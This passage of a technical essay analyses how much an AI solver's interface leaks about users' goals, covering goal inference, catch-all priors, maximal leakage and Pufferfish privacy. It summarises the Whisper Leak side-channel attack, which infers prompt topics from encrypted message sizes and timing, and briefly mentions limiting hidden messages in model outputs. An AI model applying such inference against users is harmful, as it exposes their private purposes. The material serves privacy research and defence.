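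The researchers recruited 100 Americans and showed each of them 8 of the 16 scenes, so 50 people saw each scene. The animation paused at intervals, when participants could add or remove guesses. If someone had n guesses, the researchers gave each guess a probability of 1/n. They also divided the bonus for a correct guess by n, which discouraged long lists. They left out 175 of the 800 sets of responses, from people who never changed their guesses or never removed any.

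They compared the guesses with three models:

- *Exact inference* considers every possible word, between 145 and 807 of them depending on the scene, and asks how well each would explain the moves if the person planned sensibly but imperfectly.
- *Bottom-up guessing* looks at the letters already stacked and completes them into a likely word.
- The combined model proposes words in the bottom-up way, tests them against all the moves so far, and keeps only a few.

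The test can remove guesses that no longer fit the person's actions. For example, when "i" sits on top of "n" and "k", the word "pink" comes to mind. If the person then puts "t" on top of the "p", bottom-up guessing may still suggest "pink", but the combined model drops that guess because someone spelling "pink" would have no reason to cover the "p".

The combined model's guesses overlapped with the participants' by 0.33 to 0.36, where 1 means identical guesses, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for bottom-up guessing. Random halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44. The combined model's advantage is small, and the researchers had tuned its settings to the same participants' answers. But it was about as accurate as exact inference while considering far fewer words, and it matched people best when it kept only two words. It also made some of the same mistakes as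 people in scenes whose first moves pointed to the wrong word.

The leakage depends heavily on the length of the list. If the words are equally likely, a list of 5 to 20 words has 2.3 to 4.3 bits of entropy, and a list of 145 to 807 has 7.2 to 9.7. A finished tower reveals the word completely in either case, so the same tower could leak 2.3 bits or 9.7, depending on how many words the observer considered possible.

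An observer's shortlist is a poor substitute for the full list. In a scene with 807 possible words, an analyst who treated the combined model's two words as the only remaining possibilities would report a leak of at least 8.7 bits after the first move, because two words have at most 1 bit of entropy. But the model that kept two words gave the true word an average probability of only about 15%.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could run exact inference because even this task has a complete list of possible goals, the dictionary. They based the prior probability of each word the model proposed on how often people use it. There is no comparable list of the purposes a laboratory might have.

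### Goals that the observer thinks of later

Like most programs that recognise goals, *GRAIL* (2026) works from a fixed list and leaves unknown goals to future work. Some researchers instead have a language model write the list while the program runs. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) argues that nobody can list every goal a person could express in ordinary language, so its system keeps a small set of explicit guesses. In a later version, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model proposes, removes and ranks goals as the conversation continues.

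Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested how much a list helps. Their robot assisted a simulated cook who was making one of 30 recipes and had stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". The robot could ask a question when it was unsure. These are the results of 967 trials, all with the same small language model:

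| What the robot knew in advance | Share of steps at which its best guess was right | Unnecessary steps per recipe |
|---|---|---|
| No list of recipes | 75% | 4.1 |
| The list of 30 recipes | 64% | 1.6 |
| The list, and many ways of cooking each recipe | 95% | 0 |

The list alone reduced the unnecessary steps but didn't improve the guesses, although a free-form guess may be easier to count as right. Knowing how people cook each recipe (the channel, in a leakage analysis) helped the robot much more than knowing the list (the goal space).

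A changing list also breaks the leakage formulas. Suppose the robot considers oatmeal and a parfait equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. When the cook fetches a blender, the robot adds two more recipes to its list and considers all four equally likely, which is 2 bits. Subtracting gives a leakage of −1 bit, but the two entropies describe different variables. The accuracy formula gives an infinite information gain if the true goal is one of the added recipes, because that goal's probability has risen from zero.

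*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that updating alone can't supply a new hypothesis, although larger Bayesian frameworks can make room for one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that Bayes' rule also doesn't determine how much to believe a hypothesis invented to fit the evidence. It proposes giving the hypothesis the probability it would have had at the start, based on the length of its shortest description, and then applying all the old evidence. The combined model in the block-stacking study does something similar with word frequencies. An analyst who adopts this rule has to recalculate every earlier leakage figure whenever someone thinks of a new goal.

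### One value for everything else

A simpler fix is to add a *catch-all*, a single value that stands for every goal the list doesn't name. The list is then complete by definition. In the beer example, the observer might give "something else" a probability of 10% and each of the three listed goals 30%.

The catch-all also needs a row in the channel. Someone has to decide how often laboratories with unlisted goals ask about ethanol, and the result depends heavily on the answer:

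| Assumed share of ethanol questions among unlisted goals | Posterior for "something else" | Posterior for drug filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 90% |
| 2% | 23% | 70% |
| 20% | 75% | 23% |

Under the first assumption, the catch-all hardly changes the observer's mistake. The last assumption corrects it, but an observer would probably assume 20% only after thinking of breweries or something similar.

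Physicists face the same problem when they judge theories. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) estimates how much to believe in supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the standard theory of particles. The model also covers grand unified theories, which describe three of nature's forces as one and could be true together with supersymmetry. For each piece of evidence that either idea or the two combined could explain, it adds the hypothesis that some other theory can explain it. This catch-all hypothesis makes a definite prediction, but its prior is still a matter of judgement. With queries, there is the further danger that the catch-all can explain anything a laboratory asks, if every question comes with its own hypothesis of an unlisted goal that makes the question natural.

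Data can sometimes supply the missing row. Researchers who study *website fingerprinting*, inferring which sites a person visits from the pattern of encrypted traffic, distinguish two settings. In a *closed world*, the person visits only sites on the observer's list. In an *open world*, the person may visit any site, and the observer has to recognise when a site is not on the list.

Closed worlds are still common in newer research. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts to AI models into six categories, including code generation, summarisation and mathematical reasoning, so a request for advice about a divorce would have to go into one of the six.

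Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) used real traffic as their catch-all in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*. They recorded traffic from users of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, without recording who the users were or trying to find out which sites they visited. This background traffic showed what unlisted visits generally look like. With 20,000 background samples instead of 2,000, the share of unlisted visits that set off a false alarm fell from about 0.8% to 0.2%, while the observer still detected 90% of visits to listed pages.

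An analyst of the solver could likewise collect queries from laboratories in general and use them as the row for "something else", but some of those laboratories will have goals that are on the list. Shadbeh and colleagues suspect that visits to listed pages in their background data may explain why six of the pages remained hard to detect.

Even with an accurate row for the catch-all, an analyst will miss some leakage, because the catch-all combines several goals into one. Suppose four listed goals have a probability of 20% each, and four equally likely unlisted goals share the remaining 20%. A query that reveals the exact goal leaks 2.72 bits, but the analyst will report 2.32.

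### Estimating how much is missing

The catch-all's prior doesn't have to be a guess if the analyst has a sample of goals. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which goes back to the wartime work of Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park, uses the number of goals that occur exactly once:

probability that the next goal is new ≈ K₁ / n

Here n is the number of laboratories in the sample and K₁ is the number of goals that only one of them has. If an analyst asks 200 laboratories about their goals and 12 goals come up only once, the estimate is 12/200, or 6%. The sample could easily have missed a goal that came up only once, so many such goals suggest that it did miss others. Biologists use estimates of this missing probability to decide how many more genomes to sequence, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

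For a small sample, the error can be as large as the estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for a sample of n laboratories, the average squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n in the worst case. That is a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points for 200 laboratories and about 1.1 for 5,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that without assumptions about the population, no method can guarantee a small error relative to the true missing probability, however large the sample.

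The bigger difficulty with goals is probably deciding when two of them count as the same. The estimate is zero if the analyst sorts the 200 laboratories into health and industry, because neither category has only one member, but it is 100% if the analyst uses each laboratory's full project description, because all 200 are unique. The sample also has to be random and the answers honest.

A *Dirichlet process* is a prior that always leaves room for a new goal. After n laboratories, a goal that k of them had gets probability k/(n + α), and a goal that nobody has had yet gets

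α / (n + α)

The analyst chooses the positive number α, and higher values make new goals more likely.

| α | Chance of a new goal after 200 laboratories | After 2,000 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 20% | 2.4% |

Once α is fixed, this chance is the same whether the first 200 laboratories had three different goals or 150, although the analyst can use the number of different goals to choose a better α. New goals also soon become scarce under this process. With α = 10, the expected number of different goals is about 31 among 200 laboratories and only about 54 among 2,000. That may be too few if laboratories vary as much as the people who invented games set in a bedroom for Davidson and colleagues. The analyst must also supply a distribution from which to draw each new goal, which still requires describing the whole space of possible goals.

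Neither method provides the catch-all's row in the channel, but an estimate of the missing probability limits the error in an average. Suppose 6% of laboratories have unlisted goals. Learning whether a laboratory is one of them gives at most 0.33 bits. By the chain rule, leakage about which unlisted goal a laboratory has is multiplied by 0.06 in the average. If there were 1,000 equally likely unlisted goals and a query revealed the exact one, this would add 0.60 bits. An incomplete list can therefore give a reasonable average for the whole population and still lead to completely wrong conclusions about the brewery.

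### When almost everyone has another goal

Observers often look for one goal that few people have, so "something else" may have nearly all the probability. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 90% of the laboratories that have the target goal and for 1% of the others. Its *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Probability of the target goal | Precision | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
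|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.0006 | 0 |

In the last row, a million laboratories would include 100 with the target goal. The detector would find 90 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The min-entropy leakage is zero because "something else" is still the best guess after an alarm. An analyst who gave the two values equal probabilities would overstate the mutual information by a factor of about 1,300.

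The averages also don't show how much an alarm reveals about a laboratory that has the goal. The alarm raises the observer's probability of that goal from 0.01% to 0.9%, a gain of 6.5 bits by the accuracy formula.

Mutual information can be higher for the less useful detector. Another detector might find only 20% of the target laboratories but never raise a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, its mutual information is about 0.0003 bits, half that of the first detector, although an observer could act on every alarm. For rare goals, an analyst should therefore report the precision and the share of targets found (*recall*) alongside any figure in bits.

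Research on website fingerprinting ran into this problem early. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) notes that earlier studies had discussed the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare the target is, without trying to resolve it. Shadbeh and colleagues report precision for a stated ratio r of unlisted to listed visits:

precision = hits / (hits + mix-ups + r × false alarms)

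All three terms on the right are rates, and a mix-up is when the observer mistakes one listed page for another. With ten unlisted visits for every listed one, their best method reached 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall when they trained it on one country's connections and tested it on another's. Precision falls sharply as the ratio of unlisted to listed visits rises. The detector with 90% hits and 0.2% false alarms had about 80% precision at 100 to 1, and the formula gives about 30% at 1,000 to 1 and 4% at 10,000 to 1.

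In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone who sees only the sizes and timing of encrypted messages can tell that a user is asking an AI model about a rare topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question, sent each one 100 times to 28 models, and mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They set aside a fifth of the versions for testing.

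They then projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision was 100% at a recall of 20%. At a recall of 50%, it was still 100% for eight of these but dropped to between 0.2% and 10.5% for the other nine.

The size of the test probably explains this sudden drop. A precision of 10.5% at a recall of 50% corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,300 unrelated questions, which suggests that the test contained roughly that many. Precision of 100% would then mean no false alarms among 2,300 questions, which is weak evidence about 10,000. Shadbeh and colleagues use a standard statistical correction when a test produces fewer than ten false alarms. For a single test here, that correction gives a lower limit on precision of about 1% at a recall of 20%, or 3% at a recall of 50%. The true precision may well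 be much higher, since so many models gave the same result. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, and Microsoft, where they work, describes the figures as projections limited by the amount and variety of the data. By November 2025, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed protections, and Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk with its own protection in place.

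McDonald and Bar Or also expect that several conversations from one user would give an observer more confidence. With the detector in the table, each alarm multiplies the odds of the target goal by 90. If the starting probability is 1 in 10,000, two alarms from the same laboratory raise it to 45%, and three raise it to 99%. These figures hold only if false alarms are independent, but a user with an unlisted goal can trigger them repeatedly. If the detector looks for drug makers and responds to questions about ethanol, the brewery may set it off every week.

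## Bounding leakage without saying which goal matters

An analyst who can't list every goal can instead study the interface to work out the most that any goal could leak through it. The query is the input, and the goal can be anything that influences which query a person sends. The resulting limit covers the brewery as well as the eight listed purposes, but it can be too high to be useful, and it doesn't show which goal leaked.

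### Any goal that acts through the query

In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) assume that a system's designer doesn't know what the observer wants to find out. In one of their examples, an eavesdropper sees the timing of someone's keystrokes and wants the password. The relation between passwords and timings is so complicated that the designer may as well treat it as unknown, and the same is true of the relation between goals and queries.

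Their model has three variables. X is now the query instead of the goal, Y is what the observer sees, and U is whatever the observer wants to guess, such as the laboratory's goal. U may be partly random even when the query is known. The only condition is that U affects Y through X alone, which they write as U – X – Y. In these terms, the maximal leakage defined earlier is

L(X → Y) = max_U log₂ [ chance of guessing U after seeing Y / chance of guessing U beforehand ]

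There are infinitely many possible attributes U, so this looks impossible to calculate. But Issa and colleagues prove that it equals

L(X → Y) = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y | x)

where x ranges over the queries that people might send. Neither U nor the probabilities of the queries appear in the formula.

To see why U drops out, take a single observation, such as "public, pilot". Each query produces it with some probability, and we can call the highest of these m. People with a given goal send some mixture of queries, so they can't produce the observation with a probability above m. The chance that someone has that goal and also produces the observation is therefore at most m times the goal's starting probability. Even for the best guess, it is at most m times the highest starting probability. Adding up all the observations gives

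chance afterwards ≤ [ Σ_y max_x P(y | x) ] × chance beforehand

Dividing by the chance beforehand leaves only the sum, which describes the interface and contains nothing about goals.

Interface B shows the plans for results and scale, so it has four possible outputs. Each output has some query that produces it with certainty, so the outputs' maximum probabilities sum to 4 and the maximal leakage is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Whatever the goal, seeing the output makes an observer at most four times as likely to guess it in one try, so a 1% chance rises to at most 4%. Interface A has two outputs, so its maximal leakage is 1 bit and the same 1% chance rises to at most 2%.

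The analyst needs no behavioural model to compute maximal leakage. If one laboratory in ten words its questions to seem as if they come from the other sector, the maximal leakage through A is still 1 bit, because the wording is part of the relation between U and X. If the interface itself reports the wrong sector one time in ten, the maximal leakage falls to log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or about 0.85 bits. An analyst can usually check for interface errors in the code, but checking how laboratories word their questions requires knowledge of people.

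Issa and colleagues also show that the same factor applies if the observer makes several guesses, so a 3% chance of success in three guesses rises to at most 12% with B's output. It also applies if the observer decides what to guess only after seeing the output, or values some correct guesses more than others. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2022) extends the limit to observers whose reward depends on how much probability they gave to the truth. Maximal leakage is never lower than mutual information, so no goal can have more than 2 bits of mutual information with B's output. The chance of a correct guess can rise by at most 1 − 2^(−L), which is 75 percentage points for B and 50 for A.

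Researchers in computer security had found the same formula by looking for the highest min-entropy leakage under any prior. Alvim and colleagues (2014) used it to limit leakage about secrets that a system never handles but that are correlated with its input. They connect this to the statistician Tore Dalenius, who proposed in 1977 that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) repeats a well-known example of why no useful database can achieve this. Someone who knows that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman will learn her height from a table of national averages. In the same way, a supplier may know that a certain laboratory makes pilot batches only for hospitals. Interface B never shows the sector,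 but "pilot" then reveals it to that supplier. Maximal leakage accounts for such private knowledge, because the knowledge only changes how U relates to X.

AI safety researchers have also started to use maximal leakage. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a 2025 paper, limits how much of a hidden message can pass through an AI model's output. It uses maximal leakage because the paper's limit on mutual information no longer holds once the prompt can vary.

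### When the limit is too high to help

Interfaces A and B hide most of the query, but the solver normally has to read all of it. When it does, it observes the query itself, and the maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible queries.

| What the observer sees | Possible observations | Maximal leakage (bits) | Highest possible chance for a goal that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
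| Sector (interface A) | 2 | 1 | 2% |
| Results and scale (interface B) | 4 | 2 | 4% |
| Choices from five menus with four options each | 1,024 | 10 | 100% |
| Any ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10⁴⁰ | 133 | 100% |

The bound in the last row is almost uninformative because it allows certainty about practically any goal. Free text can carry a lot that its writer means to hide. *Can You Keep a Secret?* found that stories still leaked a secret word under a stronger instruction to avoid all themes and imagery associated with it, because moving away from those associations also revealed the word. Maximal leakage is therefore most useful to developers who can have people send requests to the solver through a short form, with menus for pore size, temperature and so on.

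Adding noise instead often fails by this measure. If a laboratory's maximum price could be any number and the interface adds normally distributed noise to it, the maximal leakage is infinite, although the mutual information may be only a few bits. Issa and colleagues find that rounding generally works better. An interface that shows only which of eight price bands contains the maximum price leaks at most 3 bits.

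The limit also grows with the number of queries. For a goal that starts at 1% probability, the limit through B is 4% after one query, 16% after two, 64% after three and 100% after four. In general, n queries through B have at most 4ⁿ possible sequences of outputs, so they leak at most 2n bits.

Even a single query through B leaves common goals unprotected. If the observer's best guess starts with a 25% or greater chance of being right, multiplying that chance by four allows certainty. The best guess about a yes/no attribute always starts at 50% or more, so only a limit below 1 bit protects the attribute at all. Saeidian and colleagues think this is acceptable for databases, because easily guessed attributes mostly describe the population, and people publish statistics to reveal such facts. That argument is weaker for goals. If half of all laboratories work in health, the sector is easy to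 guess, but a particular laboratory may still want to hide it.

### Rare outputs and other routes

Maximal leakage averages over outputs, so it can hide a rare but severe leak. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common queries, and an interface shows the observer a blank screen 99.9% of the time and prints the whole query otherwise. The sum in the formula is 0.999 for the blank screen plus 1,000 × 0.001 for the printed queries. The total is 1.999, which gives about 1 bit of leakage, the same as for interface A. Issa and colleagues explicitly assume that the designer tolerates an event that reveals everything if it is rare enough. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that the average can severely underestimate the risk.

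Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, propose calculating a figure for each output instead:

ℓ(X → y) = log₂ maxₓ [ P(x | y) / P(x) ]

For the blank screen this is 0 bits, and for a printed query it is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The analyst again needs a prior, but only over queries, which can be counted in a log without inferring anyone's goal. In their 2023 paper, the same researchers prove that if no output leaks more than ε bits, no output can make an observer certain of an attribute whose most likely value had a probability below 2^(−ε) beforehand. That probability must come from the true distribution, but the result then holds for every observer who hasn't ruled anything out in advance.

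Both measures assume that the goal reaches the observer only through the query. Suppose a solver would have a 1% chance of guessing a laboratory's goal, but patents in its training data raise this to 20%. A query through B can then raise it to 80%. This fourfold increase is within the query's 2-bit limit, but the solver is now 80 times as likely to guess correctly as it would be without the patents or the query. The developers therefore can't treat 2 bits as a limit on what the solver knows about people.

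The limit can also fail when X is only the query. If the interface attaches a delivery address, the observation may depend on the goal in a way the query doesn't capture, so the analyst has to count the address as part of X. Goals that people form after reading the answer are harder to deal with. In the earlier example, a solver tosses a coin to decide whether to suggest a medical or an industrial use, and the laboratory always follows the suggestion. The suggestion doesn't depend on the query, so the maximal leakage is zero, but anyone who sees the suggestion knows what the laboratory will do.

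When the condition holds, low maximal leakage means that little leaks about any goal, but high maximal leakage doesn't show which goal leaked. For example, maximal leakage is higher for B than for A, even though B hides the sector better.

### Naming only the secrets that must stay hidden

The Pufferfish framework is a compromise between listing every goal and listing none. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, designed it so that experts in a subject could write privacy rules for their own data without being experts in privacy. The analyst supplies three things:

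- a list of possible secrets, such as "the membrane is for health"
- the pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart
- a set of plausible priors, each describing how the data might have come about and what an observer might already believe

A system satisfies the rule with parameter ε if, for every output y, every listed pair s₁ and s₂, and every listed prior,

P(y | s₁) ≤ e^ε P(y | s₂) and P(y | s₂) ≤ e^ε P(y | s₁)

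An observer who initially thinks health is twice as likely as industry to be the goal will think it between 2e^(−ε) and 2e^ε times as likely after seeing the output.

Suppose the laboratory wants to protect the pair "health" and "industry". Interface A fails for every ε, because a health laboratory always produces the output "health" and an industrial one never does. Interface B passes with ε = 0 if laboratories in both sectors have the same mixture of plans. But suppose 80% of health laboratories make their results public and only 40% of industrial ones do, with scale unrelated to either. The output "commercial" is then three times as likely from an industrial laboratory (60% against 20%), so ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1. An analyst who considered only the first prior would report no leakage about the sector. This is why Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn against relying on a single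 prior.

The pairs solve some problems with lists of goals. Kifer and Machanavajjhala require the two secrets in a pair to be mutually exclusive, but both can be false, so the analyst doesn't need a catch-all. The rule gives no guarantee for the brewery, but the brewery doesn't distort the result for health and industry. Pairs also don't have to form groups, so an analyst can require that an observer be unable to distinguish a maximum price of €5 from one of €6, or €6 from €7, without requiring the same for €5 and €50. The analyst can also protect only some distinctions, for example by hiding whether a membrane is for dialysis or drug filtering but not that it is medical.

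The analyst has to choose which priors to include, because including all of them would make the system useless. Kifer and Machanavajjhala show this for databases, where the system would have to give nearly the same outputs for any two inputs. A solver that met this standard would have to answer almost every query in the same way.

Pufferfish is also weak against repeated queries. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) constructs systems that leak nothing when run once but can reveal everything when run twice. One of these constructions is easy to adapt to queries. Suppose an interface shows each real query next to a random decoy from the other sector, always with the health query first. If the two sectors are equally likely, and so are the queries within each sector, one such pair doesn't help an observer guess the sector. But if the laboratory sends the same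 query again, it appears next to a new decoy, and the observer can tell that the repeated query is the real one.

Maximal leakage here is high enough to be a warning even for a single pair. With 1,000 possible queries in each sector, it is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 of the 11 bits needed to identify the query. Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish guarantees add up reliably only if the system also meets conditions like those of *differential privacy*, which requires that changing one record hardly changes the probability of any output.

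The table compares what the analyst has to defend under each approach. All three also need the channel from queries to observations.

| Choice | Mutual information or min-entropy leakage for a named goal | Maximal leakage | Pufferfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which goals to include | A complete list, or a catch-all | None | Only the secrets to protect |
| Which goals count as the same | A rule that sorts goals into groups | None | Pairs to keep indistinguishable |
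| Prior | One | Only which queries are possible | A set of plausible ones |
| How goals lead to queries | A behavioural model | Only that goals act through the query | A model within each prior |

Maximal leakage requires the fewest assumptions, and most of them are about the system rather than people. It suits a developer who wants an upper bound on leakage through a narrow interface. Pufferfish is probably better for a laboratory that knows what it has to hide and from whom. Measuring leakage about a named goal requires the most assumptions, but it is the only one of the three approaches that estimates how much an observer would typically learn about that goal.

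### What a report on a named goal should state

Neither Issa and colleagues nor Kifer and Machanavajjhala give a format for reporting leakage about human goals, so the items below come from the choices that changed the figures in earlier examples. An analyst might fill in a report for interfaces A and B as follows, though the probabilities here are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | One query, seen through A or B |
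| Goal space | The eight purposes of the membrane laboratory, plus "something else" |
| Equivalence relation | Two listed goals are the same if they share a sector, a plan for results and a scale |
| Prior | 12% for each listed purpose, meant as its frequency among laboratories that use the solver |
| Behavioural model | Every query from a laboratory with a listed purpose shows its real sector and plans |
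| Catch-all | 4%, with queries spread evenly over the possible outputs |

The entry for the prior says whose probabilities they are, since the solver's beliefs or an informed observer's would give other figures. The report should then give results under at least two definitions of the secret, and show the chance of a correct guess as well as the bits:

| Secret | Mutual information through A (bits) | Chance of a correct guess before and after A | Mutual information through B (bits) | Chance of a correct guess before and after B |
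|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full purpose | 0.96 | 12%, 24% | 1.92 | 12%, 48% |
| Sector | 0.96 | 48%, 96% | 0 | 48%, 48% |
| Results and scale together | 0 | 24%, 24% | 1.92 | 24%, 96% |
| Any goal that acts only through the query | At most 1 | At most doubles | At most 2 | At most quadruples |

The last row gives the maximal leakage, which doesn't depend on any of the entries about goals, so a reader who rejects all of those entries can still use it.

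A good report would also show how much its results depend on its weakest assumptions. If one in ten listed laboratories phrases its query so that it seems to come from the other sector, the mutual information between A's output and the sector falls from 0.96 bits to 0.51, and the chance of a correct guess after seeing the output falls from 96% to 86%. The assumption about unlisted queries matters less. If they all produced the same output instead of being spread evenly across the outputs, no mutual information figure in the table would change by more than 0.08 bits, and the chances of a correct guess would stay the same.

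The catch-all's probability matters much more. Suppose it is 20% instead of 4%, which leaves 10% for each listed purpose. Before the query, the best guess about the full purpose is then "something else", which has a 20% chance of being right, and seeing A's output doesn't improve that chance. The min-entropy leakage through A falls from 1 bit to zero, while the mutual information falls only from 0.96 bits to 0.80.
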